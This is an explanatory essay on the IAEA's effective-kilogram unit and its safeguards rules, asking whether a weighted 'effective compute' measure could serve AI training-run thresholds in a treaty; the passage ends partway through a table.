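# The IAEA effective kilogram and whether "effective compute" could serve an AI treaty in the same way

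## Nuclear safeguards, AI training compute and the need for a common unit

The effective kilogram is a unit that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses to measure plutonium, uranium and thorium on one scale, even though a kilogram of one can be far more useful for making a bomb than a kilogram of another. The agency multiplies the weight of each material by a factor, and the total helps determine how often inspectors may visit a site. Effective compute is a similar measure for artificial intelligence (AI). It takes the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and adjusts it for the efficiency of the training method. The comparison matters because several groups have drafted treaties that would restrict large training runs, and such treaties have to define "large".

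### The materials

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7% is uranium-235. Of the two, a nuclear weapon needs uranium-235 because it is fissile, meaning that neutrons of any energy can split it, and enough of it in one place will sustain a chain reaction.

Enrichment plants split uranium into a stream richer in uranium-235 and a remainder called depleted uranium. In safeguards, "enrichment" also means the combined weight of uranium-235 and uranium-233 divided by the total weight of the uranium. Natural uranium has an enrichment of about 0.007, and typical power-reactor fuel has one of 0.03 to 0.05. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) classes uranium as high enriched at 0.2 (20%) or above and as low enriched below that.

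Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but reactors make it. An atom of uranium-238 captures a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239, which is fissile. In the same way, thorium-232, found in natural thorium metal, becomes uranium-233, which is also fissile. Neither uranium-238 nor thorium can make a bomb core by itself, but a state with a suitable reactor can turn both into material that can.

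The IAEA's Statute, its founding charter, defines two classes of material, which together are called "nuclear material". Source material covers natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Special fissionable material covers plutonium-239, uranium-233 and any uranium enriched in uranium-235 or uranium-233. A material's class is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Ordinary reactor fuel is special fissionable material, like weapons plutonium, but nobody could build a weapon from it without enriching it further.

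### Why weight alone will not do

The IAEA compares hazards using the significant quantity, the approximate amount of a material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 10 tonnes for natural uranium, so a kilogram of plutonium is a larger fraction of a significant quantity (an eighth) than a tonne of natural uranium (a tenth). Plutonium can also be made into a weapon much faster. According to the IAEA glossary, turning plutonium metal into finished weapon components takes seven to ten days, compared with three to twelve months for natural or low-enriched uranium, assuming the state already has the plants it needs.

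If an inspectorate applied lighter rules to any site with less than 100 kg of nuclear material, a store with 99 kg of plutonium would qualify for them. A laboratory with 101 kg of natural uranium would fall under the full rules, even though it holds about a hundredth of a significant quantity and the plutonium store holds about twelve.

A separate limit for each material would be better, but a site could then stay just below the limits for plutonium, high-enriched uranium and low-enriched uranium at the same time, and hold nearly three times the hazard that any one limit allows. Material also changes category, as when a power reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium as it runs.

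A common unit deals with both problems. The drafters choose a reference material, give every other material a weight relative to it, and set one limit on the sum. The effective kilogram uses plutonium as its reference and counts a kilogram of natural uranium as one ten-thousandth of a kilogram of plutonium, a wider gap than the significant quantities imply. Setting these weights requires a judgement about hazard, and once the weights are in an agreement, everyone who uses the total relies on that judgement.

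### The treaty and the model agreement

The duty to accept inspection comes from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

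Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. To verify this, Article III requires each of these states to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards (accounting, inspection and monitoring) on all source and special fissionable material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. In return, Article IV protects a right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

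The treaty contains no formula or inspection schedule and leaves both to the agreements. In April 1971 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model for these agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known in the field by its document number, INFCIRC/153. An agreement on this model with a non-nuclear-weapon state is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA's account of its safeguards work lists only three non-nuclear-weapon parties to the treaty that had not brought the required agreement into force by the end of 2024.

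INFCIRC/153 works much like a financial audit. The state keeps records of the nuclear material at each site and reports every change. IAEA inspectors compare the reports with the records and take their own measurements, and they can use seals and surveillance equipment to confirm that nothing has moved between visits. The stated objective is the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons or to unknown purposes. The system does not cover mines and ore-processing plants. The full procedures begin once the material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

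Inspectors cannot watch everything equally closely, and the states that negotiated the model agreement did not want them to. Paragraph 6 therefore concentrates verification on the stages of the fuel cycle that handle material from which weapons "could readily be made", and calls for as little as possible elsewhere. That principle is hard to apply without numbers, because the operators of a fuel plant and of a plutonium store will each have their own view of how much inspection is reasonable. The effective kilogram, defined in paragraph 104, supplies the numbers. A state with more effective kilograms faces more inspection and must give the IAEA more notice, but the agreement does not limit how many it may hold.

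### Counting the work that goes into an AI model

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps as computers process data. For a language model, the data are split into tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word.

All of this is arithmetic, which can be counted. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer uses to train a model. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which is the speed of a chip. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled and operations per second to the car's speed.

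Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. (Some models use only part of their parameters on any given token, and for those the rule counts only the active part.)

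GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

which agrees with the 3 × 10²³ that Pistillo and colleagues quote from the research group Epoch AI.

Total training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, the GPT-3 run would occupy about 1,700 A100s for a week. A real run would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. The quoted speed also applies only to 16-bit numbers, and the A100 runs at other speeds in other formats. Operations are therefore not quite equivalent, even before accounting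 for the efficiency of the training method.

There is also no agreed standard for whether to count the compute developers usually spend refining a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, on the grounds that it was small and that many downstream developers repeat the work. The European Union's AI Act leans towards including it. The difference may not matter much for an order-of-magnitude limit. Between 2010 and May 2024 the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold every year, so a disagreement of ten or twenty per cent amounted to a few weeks of growth.

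The number of operations used to train a model is a rough guide to its risk. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or if they pursue the wrong goals. A developer can also estimate the total before training begins, and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it without seeing the model's design. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler think training compute is the best first filter regulators have, though they also call it "an imperfect proxy for risk".

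Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability partly because researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, finding methods that need less compute to reach a given level of performance. If a new method halves the compute required, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP can produce a model as capable as one that used to take 10²⁵, and a limit set at 10²⁵ will no longer cover it.

A FLOP count, like a weight of nuclear material in kilograms, is easy to state and to add up, but equal amounts can represent quite different hazards.

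### What a trigger would do

In a treaty on AI training, the trigger would be the quantity above which the treaty's duties apply. Suppose the parties agree that any run above 10²⁵ FLOP needs a licence. Before starting a run, a developer estimates its compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer can go ahead with no further duties under the treaty. At 3 × 10²⁵, the developer must apply to a national or international authority, which may demand safety tests or an inspector's access to the data centre before it allows the run. The trigger only has to pick out runs that deserve a closer look, not establish whether a model is dangerous. It must do so early, with little effort, and in a way that rival governments will accept.

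Domestic laws, including the EU's AI Act, already use triggers of this sort, but as of December 2026 no treaty does. There are only proposals, which differ considerably. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, compares eight of them. Four leave the limit open and concentrate on verification. The other four name figures that vary widely. The drafts by Miotti and by Aguirre would require licensing or monitoring above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit training above 10²⁷. One by Scher would begin regulating at 10²² and prohibit training at 10²⁴. Al Ramiah's would prohibit it at 10²⁵, with no lower tier.

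A run the size of GPT-3's, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would therefore be regulated under Scher's draft but fall below the training limits in the other three. GPT-3 is a very old and weak model by 2026, so this difference reflects a disagreement about how much caution the world needs, which no choice of unit will resolve. But all four drafts set their limits in plain FLOP, so whichever figure the parties chose, the capability it allowed would change as methods improve.

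Many of these writers draw on the IAEA. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the agency's verification system as a model for combining customer checks at cloud companies, tamper-resistant monitoring on chips and physical audits of data centres. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes an equivalent of the IAEA's special inspections, which are additional to its routine ones. One trigger would be a training run above a compute threshold agreed by many states. Most recently, on 18 November 2026, Martin and Kelly argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the development of the most advanced models can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

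Comparisons between nuclear safeguards and AI treaties often cover inspections, but the accounting unit gets less attention. Inspectors need a unit to decide whether a site has too much of what they are counting. Nuclear negotiators agreed on a short list of weights for materials of very different hazard and based rules on the weighted total. AI negotiators would have to compare operations run on different chips, in different number formats and with training methods that keep improving. Could a weighted count of operations serve an AI treaty in the way the effective kilogram serves nuclear safeguards?

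## How the effective kilogram is calculated and what it decides

The whole calculation fits in a small table. Paragraph 104 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement, gives each kind of nuclear material a factor.

| Material | Factor | Weight that makes one effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 | 1 kg |
| Uranium at 1% enrichment and above | enrichment squared | 1.23 kg at 90%, 25 kg at 20%, 494 kg at 4.5% |
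| Uranium between 0.5% and 1%, including natural uranium | 0.0001 | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5% or below | 0.00005 | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 0.00005 | 20 tonnes |

The formula takes enrichment as a fraction, so uranium at 4.5% has a factor of 0.045², or 0.002025. Suppose a research institute holds 0.3 kg of plutonium, 200 kg of uranium at 4.5% and 3 tonnes of natural uranium. Its total is

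(0.3 × 1) + (200 × 0.002025) + (3,000 × 0.0001) = 0.3 + 0.405 + 0.3 = 1.005 effective kilograms

The plutonium would fit in a matchbox, and it counts for as much as the three tonnes of natural uranium.

The scale is continuous at 1% enrichment, because 0.01 squared is 0.0001, the fixed factor that applies just below that point. At 0.5% the factor halves, so twenty tonnes of uranium count as two effective kilograms at 0.51% enrichment but only one at 0.5%. The fixed factor also makes natural uranium count for about twice as much as squaring would, since its enrichment is about 0.0071, and the square of that is roughly 0.00005.

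The formula squares the enrichment, as does the IAEA's older safeguards system, so an accountant has to calculate each batch separately instead of using an average. A hundred kilograms of uranium at 20% and a hundred at 1% total 4.01 effective kilograms, while two hundred kilograms at the average enrichment of 10.5% total 2.2. An operator who blended the two batches would therefore cut the site's total almost in half without removing any uranium.

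The state's records already contain the data required to calculate effective kilograms. For each batch of enriched uranium, they list the total grams of uranium and the combined grams of uranium-235 and uranium-233, which is enough to calculate the enrichment. They list plutonium separately from uranium, even when a single fuel rod contains both.

Enrichment raises the number of effective kilograms. Suppose a plant takes in 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which is one effective kilogram, and makes reactor fuel enriched to 4.5%, leaving depleted uranium at 0.25%. It produces about 1,085 kg of enriched uranium and 8.9 tonnes of depleted uranium, which together count as 2.6 effective kilograms. If the plant instead enriched the uranium to 90%, the same 10 tonnes would yield only about 51 kg of enriched uranium, but the total would be about 42 effective kilograms.

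Using fuel in a reactor also raises the number of effective kilograms it counts as. A tonne of fresh uranium fuel enriched to 4.5% counts as about two. After use in a power reactor, it typically contains around 10 kg of plutonium, which counts as ten.

So a site's effective kilograms can rise or fall even when nothing enters or leaves, which makes the unit useless for checking whether material is missing. Accounts of the material must balance in grams and kilograms of each element. The IAEA uses effective kilograms only where a rule depends on how much material is present.

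### Facilities and shipments

Paragraph 106 defines reactors, enrichment plants, fuel fabrication plants and the other main installations of the nuclear industry as "facilities", however little material they hold. Any other place is a facility if people customarily use more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material there. A place where they customarily use one effective kilogram or less is a "location outside facilities", which might be a university laboratory or a firm that uses depleted uranium as radiation shielding.

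The classification determines how much the state has to tell the IAEA. For a location outside facilities, the state sends the address, the user's name and a general description of what the material is for and how the user accounts for it. For a facility, it also sends the design, including the general layout, the equipment that handles the material, the material's route through the building and the procedures for measuring it. Inspectors may then visit to check that the building matches that design.

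Under modified Code 3.1, a rule the IAEA's Board approved in 1992, a state sends the agency early design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises someone else to build one. The older deadline was 180 days before the facility received nuclear material.

The research institute holds 1.005 effective kilograms, just enough to make it a facility. If it gave away 50 kg of its natural uranium, it would hold exactly one effective kilogram and become a location outside facilities, even though it would still have all its plutonium.

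A state must also notify the IAEA before sending more than one effective kilogram abroad. It does so once the contract is in place, normally at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping. The notice includes a description of the material, its destination, the travel dates and the point at which the other country takes responsibility for it. Inspectors can then identify and measure the material and put seals on it, but they may not delay the shipment.

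The deadline for imports is looser. The receiving state notifies the IAEA as early as possible, and no later than the day it takes responsibility for the material. The five nuclear-weapon states are not bound by these rules, but according to the IAEA glossary they have volunteered to notify the IAEA at least ten days before exporting more than one effective kilogram to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

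To stop exporters from avoiding notice by splitting up a large shipment, the notice rule also applies when several shipments to the same state within three months are each below one effective kilogram but exceed it in total. Two loads of 9 tonnes of natural uranium, at 0.9 effective kilograms each, would therefore need notice if they went to the same country in the same month.

If the two loads went to different countries, the state would not have to give the IAEA advance notice. The IAEA would still learn of them, because the state has to report every export within 30 days of the end of the month, but inspectors would have lost the chance to examine the material before it left.

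### Inspection ceilings

The model agreement caps the number of routine inspections, partly according to how many effective kilograms a site holds or processes in a year, whichever is larger. The amount processed, called annual throughput, is the material that leaves the plant in a year at nominal capacity. The rule includes it because a plant can hold little at any one time and still process a great deal. If the larger figure is five effective kilograms or less, the IAEA may make at most one routine inspection a year. The research institute would be in this group.

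Paragraph 80 sets a maximum number of inspection person-days for sites above five effective kilograms. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to the site for up to eight hours, so an hour's work still counts as a full person-day. A person-year is 300 person-days. In the table, E is the larger of inventory and annual throughput, in effective kilograms.

| Type of facility, above five effective kilograms | Most routine inspection per year |
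|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days |
| Other facility with plutonium or with uranium above 5% | 30 × √E person-days, with a minimum ceiling of 450 |
| Any other facility | 100 + 0.4 × E person-days |

The original booklet of the agreement gives the formula as 30 × √E, but the copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists omits the square root sign and prints 30 × E. For a plant with 1,000 kg of plutonium, the original formula gives a ceiling of about 949 person-days of inspection a year, while the misprinted one gives 30,000, or a hundred person-years. Because of the square root, a plant with four times as much plutonium has a ceiling only twice as high.

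For a small plutonium plant, the 450-person-day minimum sets the ceiling on routine inspection, because 30 × √E does not reach 450 until the plant has 225 effective kilograms. A laboratory that goes from 5 kg of plutonium to 6 kg moves from one routine inspection a year to a ceiling of 450 person-days a year, and the ceiling stays there until the laboratory has more than 225 kg.

The square root in the ceiling formula also cancels the squaring of enrichment. If a plant handles W kilograms of uranium at enrichment e, its total E is W × e² effective kilograms, so the ceiling of 30 × √E equals 30 × e × √W. Doubling the enrichment therefore quadruples the effective kilograms but only doubles the ceiling, as long as the plant is above the minimum.

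The ceiling depends on the type of facility and whether enrichment is above 5%, as well as on the weighted total. A fuel plant that produces 100 tonnes a year at exactly 5% has a throughput of 250 effective kilograms, so its ceiling is 100 + 0.4 × 250, or 200 person-days. At 6%, the same tonnage comes to 360 effective kilograms, which is only 44% more, but the ceiling nearly triples to about 569 person-days because the square-root formula now applies.

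The ceiling on inspections depends on the type of facility as well as the number of effective kilograms. A power reactor with 100 tonnes of spent fuel in its pond has about a tonne of plutonium on site, or 1,000 effective kilograms. Its ceiling is 50 person-days of routine inspection a year, while a plant that handled the same plutonium as powder would have a ceiling of 949. This is probably because reactor fuel stays in sealed assemblies, which inspectors can count and identify one by one. They have to measure powders and liquids, and every measurement has some error. For a reactor, the five-kilogram test determines only whether it gets more than one routine inspection a year, and effective kilograms above that threshold make no further difference.

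These figures are ceilings, and the IAEA is supposed to stay well below them where it can. Under paragraph 78, it must keep routine inspections to the minimum that works. To decide how much is enough, it considers the form of the material, the quality of the state's own accounting, how far the state's nuclear industry depends on other countries, and improvements in inspection technology. It then agrees with the state on an estimate of the actual inspection effort for each facility. Since the early 2000s, the IAEA has also been designing a separate inspection approach for each state as a whole, so the actual effort depends even less on a formula.

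The ceilings do not limit special inspections, which the IAEA can seek if it decides it lacks the information it needs to do its job.

### Exemption uses a different scale

Material is not exempt from safeguards just because it amounts to less than one effective kilogram. The exemption rules are in paragraph 37, which sets its own weight limits. The two are easy to confuse because a state can have at most ten tonnes of natural uranium exempted, and ten tonnes of natural uranium is also one effective kilogram.

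Under paragraph 37, a state can ask the IAEA to exempt from safeguards up to one kilogram in total of special fissionable material, the class that includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as its weight multiplied by its enrichment, and uranium enriched to less than 20% counts as its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. At exactly 20%, both formulas count a kilogram of uranium as 0.2 kilograms.

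Natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium have separate caps outside this scale. The cap is 10 tonnes for natural uranium and depleted uranium above 0.5% enrichment combined, 20 tonnes for depleted uranium at or below 0.5%, and 20 tonnes for thorium. The IAEA's Board can raise any of these limits if it does so for all states.

Between 1% and 20% enrichment, a kilogram of uranium therefore weighs exactly five times as much on the exemption scale as it does in effective kilograms. At 90% the gap has nearly closed, with a factor of 0.9 on the exemption scale against 0.81. The research institute's stock looks quite different on the two scales:

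| Material | Effective kilograms | Exemption scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 kg plutonium | 0.300 | 0.300 kg |
| 200 kg uranium at 4.5% | 0.405 | 2.025 kg |
| 3 tonnes natural uranium | 0.300 | outside the scale (3 tonnes of the 10-tonne cap) |
| Total | 1.005 | 2.325 kg, against a cap of 1 kg |

If the institute held all the country's nuclear material, the state could have all the natural uranium exempted, but the rest would be well over the limit. It could have the plutonium and about 69 kg of the enriched uranium exempted. The remaining 131 kg of enriched uranium would stay under safeguards.

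The caps apply to the whole state, and a state can use all of them at once. It could have one kilogram of plutonium, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of depleted uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium exempted, for a total of four effective kilograms. A common unit avoids this stacking, but the drafters evidently thought it tolerable at such small quantities.

Safeguards have to apply to exempt material again if a state wants to process or store it together with safeguarded material. A state that has also signed an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access, still has to report where its exempt material is and what it is for.

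Paragraph 36 also allows exemptions based on the material's use or type. One covers gram quantities of special fissionable material in instrument sensors. Another covers plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238, a mixture the IAEA does not class as directly usable in weapons. Under paragraph 104, a kilogram of that plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, but it can still be exempt.

### When safeguards end

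Exempt material can come back under safeguards, but safeguards can also end permanently, and neither scale is used to decide when. Under paragraph 11, they end when the IAEA determines that the material has been consumed, is too dilute to use in any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards, or cannot practicably be recovered. They also end in the exporting state once another state has taken responsibility for a shipment.

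If a manufacturer uses uranium in an alloy or a ceramic, for example, and the state and the IAEA agree that the uranium cannot practicably be recovered, safeguards on it end, even if there are 10 tonnes. If it can be recovered, safeguards do not end, but the state can ask for an exemption because the use is non-nuclear. Even a few grams of pure plutonium, a tiny fraction of an effective kilogram, stay under safeguards unless the state asks for an exemption.

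Waste is harder to judge because the concentration and chemical form of the nuclear material matter more than the amount. A gram of plutonium is easy to recover from a flask but of little use when spread through a tonne of concrete. The glossary defines waste in those terms but doesn't specify a concentration, and safeguards on waste end only if the IAEA finds that the technical conditions are met.

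If the waste does not meet the conditions but the state has no plans to recover the material, the state and the IAEA consult about what measures to apply. The material remains under safeguards as "retained waste", although it no longer appears in the site's inventory. Where an Additional Protocol is in force, the state must also tell the IAEA about the location or further processing of some waste containing plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233 after safeguards on it have ended.

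### Small quantities protocols

Many states have almost no nuclear material, and for them the full procedures would be mostly unnecessary paperwork. In 1974 the IAEA introduced a standard small quantities protocol, which is added to a state's comprehensive safeguards agreement and suspends most of the detailed procedures while the state remains eligible.

To be eligible under the 1974 text, a state must have less nuclear material than the amounts in paragraph 37 and none in a facility. Paragraph 37 sets the limits for exemptions, but here they apply to all the state's nuclear material, not only to what it asks the IAEA to exempt. The effective kilogram matters to the second condition because it is part of the definition of a facility. A state whose only nuclear material was the research institute's stock would fail both conditions, because it would have 2.325 kg, above the 1 kg limit, and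 1.005 effective kilograms in one place.

Under the original protocol, the IAEA largely had to take a state's word that it was still below the limits, which was an obvious flaw. The state had to report its imports and exports once a year and send design information before putting nuclear material into a facility, but it did not have to give the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material or let inspectors in. A compute threshold would have the same flaw if governments or developers reported their own compute.

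In 2005 the Board of Governors concluded that the original text was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised one. The quantity limits stayed the same, but states now had to submit an initial report and accept inspections. Under the revised text, a state also loses eligibility earlier, when it decides to build a facility or authorises one, rather than when nuclear material arrives.

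The change did not apply automatically to states that already had the old text, and some kept it for a long time. In 2024 the IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 all still had the original protocol, and the agency no longer draws conclusions for such states. Several of the 15 have since given up the original protocol. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA recorded that Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia had amended their protocols and that Saudi Arabia had rescinded its own.

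Saudi Arabia was the most awkward case, because its nuclear plans went beyond what its protocol was designed to cover. According to Ahmad (2024), a researcher at King Saud University, the protocol's original text applied to the country because it had little nuclear material or activity. But it was building a low-power research reactor in Riyadh, which Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities* (2023) described as near completion.

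A reactor counts as a facility whatever its size, so putting nuclear material into it would have ended the protocol, even if the amount were far below one effective kilogram. Until then, the IAEA had no general right to inspect a country that was preparing for nuclear power and whose crown prince had said it would develop nuclear weapons if Iran did.

The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, announced in September 2023 that the kingdom had decided to rescind the protocol. He later told the IAEA's General Conference that it had made the formal request in July 2024, according to VOA, the US-funded broadcaster. The ordinary rules now apply there, including the ones that use effective kilograms. If the Riyadh reactor holds five effective kilograms or less, the IAEA can make one routine inspection a year. If it holds more, the limit is 50 person-days of routine inspection a year.

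Much larger plants may follow. The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026 that could allow the kingdom to enrich uranium to as much as 20%. It regards the deal as a serious step backwards for non-proliferation. At that enrichment, 25 kg of uranium make one effective kilogram. Any enrichment plant would count as a facility from the start, and one that enriched uranium above 5% and had more than five effective kilograms would have an inspection ceiling of at least 450 person-days a year.

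The ceiling applies to routine inspections at plants the IAEA knows about. The IAEA looks for undeclared plants mainly under an Additional Protocol, which the agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt, according to the Arms Control Association. It provides instead for a bilateral safeguards agreement, whose extra measures cover only declared facilities where the two countries cooperate.

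## Where the weights came from and how well they follow the weapons hazard

The square of enrichment was already ten years old when the IAEA's Board approved INFCIRC/153. It appears in the appendix to the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), the agency's first set of inspection rules, which has the document number INFCIRC/26. Those rules covered little more than research reactors and small power reactors, and they left very small stocks alone. Safeguards did not attach to the enriched uranium or plutonium that the agency supplied until a country's peaceful stock passed 200 grams of plutonium, uranium-233 or fully enriched uranium. Partly enriched uranium had to fit into that limit somehow, and the appendix supplied an equation:

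uranium equivalent to 0.2 kg of fully enriched uranium = 0.2 ÷ enrichment² (in kg)

With enrichment as a fraction, this formula gives 5 kg at 20% and 80 kg at 5%. To match a different amount of fully enriched uranium, the user replaces the 0.2 with that amount. One kilogram of fully enriched uranium therefore matches 25 kg at 20%, as it does today.

The fixed factors for natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium probably come from the same document. The 1961 rules allowed a state to send small amounts of material away for processing with safeguards suspended. The limits were 1 kg of plutonium or its equivalent, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of uranium depleted below 0.5%, and 20 tonnes of thorium. Each of those amounts is one effective kilogram under paragraph 104. If the factors came from these limits, they began as round tonnages that suited an administrative rule and need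 not have been based on any measurement.

The agency replaced these rules in 1965 with a system known as INFCIRC/66, which it extended to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to conversion and fuel fabrication plants in 1968 (IAEA, *The Agency's Safeguards System*, 1968). Under the earlier rules, accountants worked out how much uranium would equal a kilogram. Under INFCIRC/66, they instead multiplied the uranium's weight by the square of its enrichment. INFCIRC/153 kept that formula.

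The exemption scale also uses the old form. Below 20% enrichment, its 1 kg cap lets a state have up to 0.2 ÷ enrichment² kg exempted, which is the 1961 equation with the same 0.2 constant.

The drafters gave no reason for the square in 1961, and no explanation seems to have been published elsewhere. The square can still be compared with the two hazards it could plausibly stand for: how much uranium a bomb needs, and how much work remains before the uranium is ready for one.

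### How much uranium a bomb needs

In 1954 the United States was preparing to export research reactors under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. The government's policy was that the fuel should be "of less than weapons grade", but no official had decided what that meant. Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote a memorandum proposing an answer. According to Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, he estimated the uranium needed for a one-kiloton weapon, in the type of design that uses the least material, as

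uranium needed = 2 ÷ C^1.7 (in kg)

where C is the fraction of uranium-235. The formula gives 2 kg for fully enriched uranium and about 31 kg at 20%. A kilogram at 20% is therefore worth 2 ÷ 31, or 0.065, of a fully enriched kilogram. The effective kilogram makes it 0.04.

Brown and Glaser's history contains no evidence linking the two formulas. The IAEA's drafters may have rounded the exponent of 1.7 to 2, but other people could have derived a similar curve from the physics.

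Later calculations support Hafstad's figure. The quantity to look at is the bare critical mass, the smallest sphere of metal that can sustain a chain reaction with nothing around it to reflect neutrons back. Forsberg, Hopper and colleagues (1998), in *Definition of Weapons-Usable Uranium-233*, put it at 47.5 kg for pure uranium-235 and about 750 kg at 20%, which is a ratio of 0.063. Their figures for uranium-233 diluted with uranium-238 cover more of the range:

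| Uranium-233 content | Bare critical mass | Weight relative to pure uranium-233 | Square of enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19.8 kg | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 57.5 kg | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 275 kg | 0.059 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 996 kg | 0.016 | 0.01 |

Weighting uranium by the square of its enrichment matches the physics very well at high enrichment, but gives uranium too little weight as enrichment drops. At 20%, uranium counts for about two thirds of what its critical mass would justify.

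At low enrichments, the effective kilogram overstates the hazard. Hafstad put the minimum enrichment for an explosion, with any amount of material, at about 5%, and Forsberg and colleagues calculated a limit of 5.4%. Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory, had told Hafstad that uranium at 10% was unsuitable for any practical weapon, so he judged it safe in any quantity. On his view, uranium at or below 10% should have a weight of zero. The effective kilogram gives it a weight of 0.01 at 10% and 0.0025 at 5%, so 100 tonnes of 5% reactor fuel count as much as 250 kg of plutonium.

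The weights at the low-enriched end of the scale make sense only as a rough allowance for indirect routes to a bomb, since low-enriched uranium can't be used in one directly. A state can enrich reactor fuel further, or irradiate it and extract the plutonium, and an inspectorate that ignored both routes would not be much use.

### How much enrichment work remains

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The calculation begins with a value function, which assigns a number to uranium of each enrichment x:

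V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The function is zero at 50%, where the two isotopes are most thoroughly mixed, and rises towards either pure isotope. The separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what entered:

work = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)

Tails are the depleted uranium left over. Suppose a plant takes in 10 tonnes of natural uranium and leaves tails at 0.3%. If it makes 5% fuel, the product is 874 kg with a value of 2.65 per kilogram, and the tails are 9,126 kg with a value of 5.77 per kilogram. The feed had a value of 4.87 per kilogram. The work comes to about 6,300 units. Repeating the sum for higher enrichments gives:

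| Enrichment reached | Uranium produced | Separative work | Share of the work to 90% | Effective kilograms in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 874 kg | 6,295 | 71% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 209 kg | 7,994 | 90% | 8.3 |
| 60% | 69 kg | 8,632 | 98% | 24.8 |
| 90% | 46 kg | 8,840 | 100% | 37.1 |

*The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, published by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), gives much the same result for a smaller batch. Enriching 5,640 kg of natural uranium to 93% takes 5,000 units of work, and 4,510 of those are complete when the uranium reaches 19.9%.

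The early stages take most of the work because most of the unwanted atoms leave then. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 5% there are 19, and at 20% there are only four. If a set of centrifuges needed 100 days to take this batch to 90%, it would reach 5% on day 71 and 20% on day 90. (This leaves out any time spent rearranging the machines.)

The effective kilogram reflects very little of this early work. When a batch reaches 20% enrichment, 90% of the work is done, but the batch has only 22% of the effective kilograms it will have at the end. A kilogram at 20% takes about 38 units of work to produce and a kilogram at 90% takes about 193. The 20% kilogram therefore takes about a fifth of the work, but it counts for only a twentieth as much in effective kilograms.

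The work needed to produce a kilogram of enriched uranium rises roughly in proportion to its enrichment, so a unit that tracked this work would multiply weight by enrichment rather than by enrichment squared. The exemption scale uses this simple multiplication for uranium enriched to 20% or more.

Squaring the enrichment therefore gives uranium enriched to between 20% and 60% less weight than the bomb physics would, and much less than the enrichment work would. A state could get close to a weapon while keeping its effective kilograms low by stockpiling uranium in this range.

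### Why significant quantities give a different answer

The effective kilogram does not agree with the significant quantity, because one significant quantity converts into different numbers of effective kilograms for different materials.

| Material | One significant quantity | Total weight | Effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|---|
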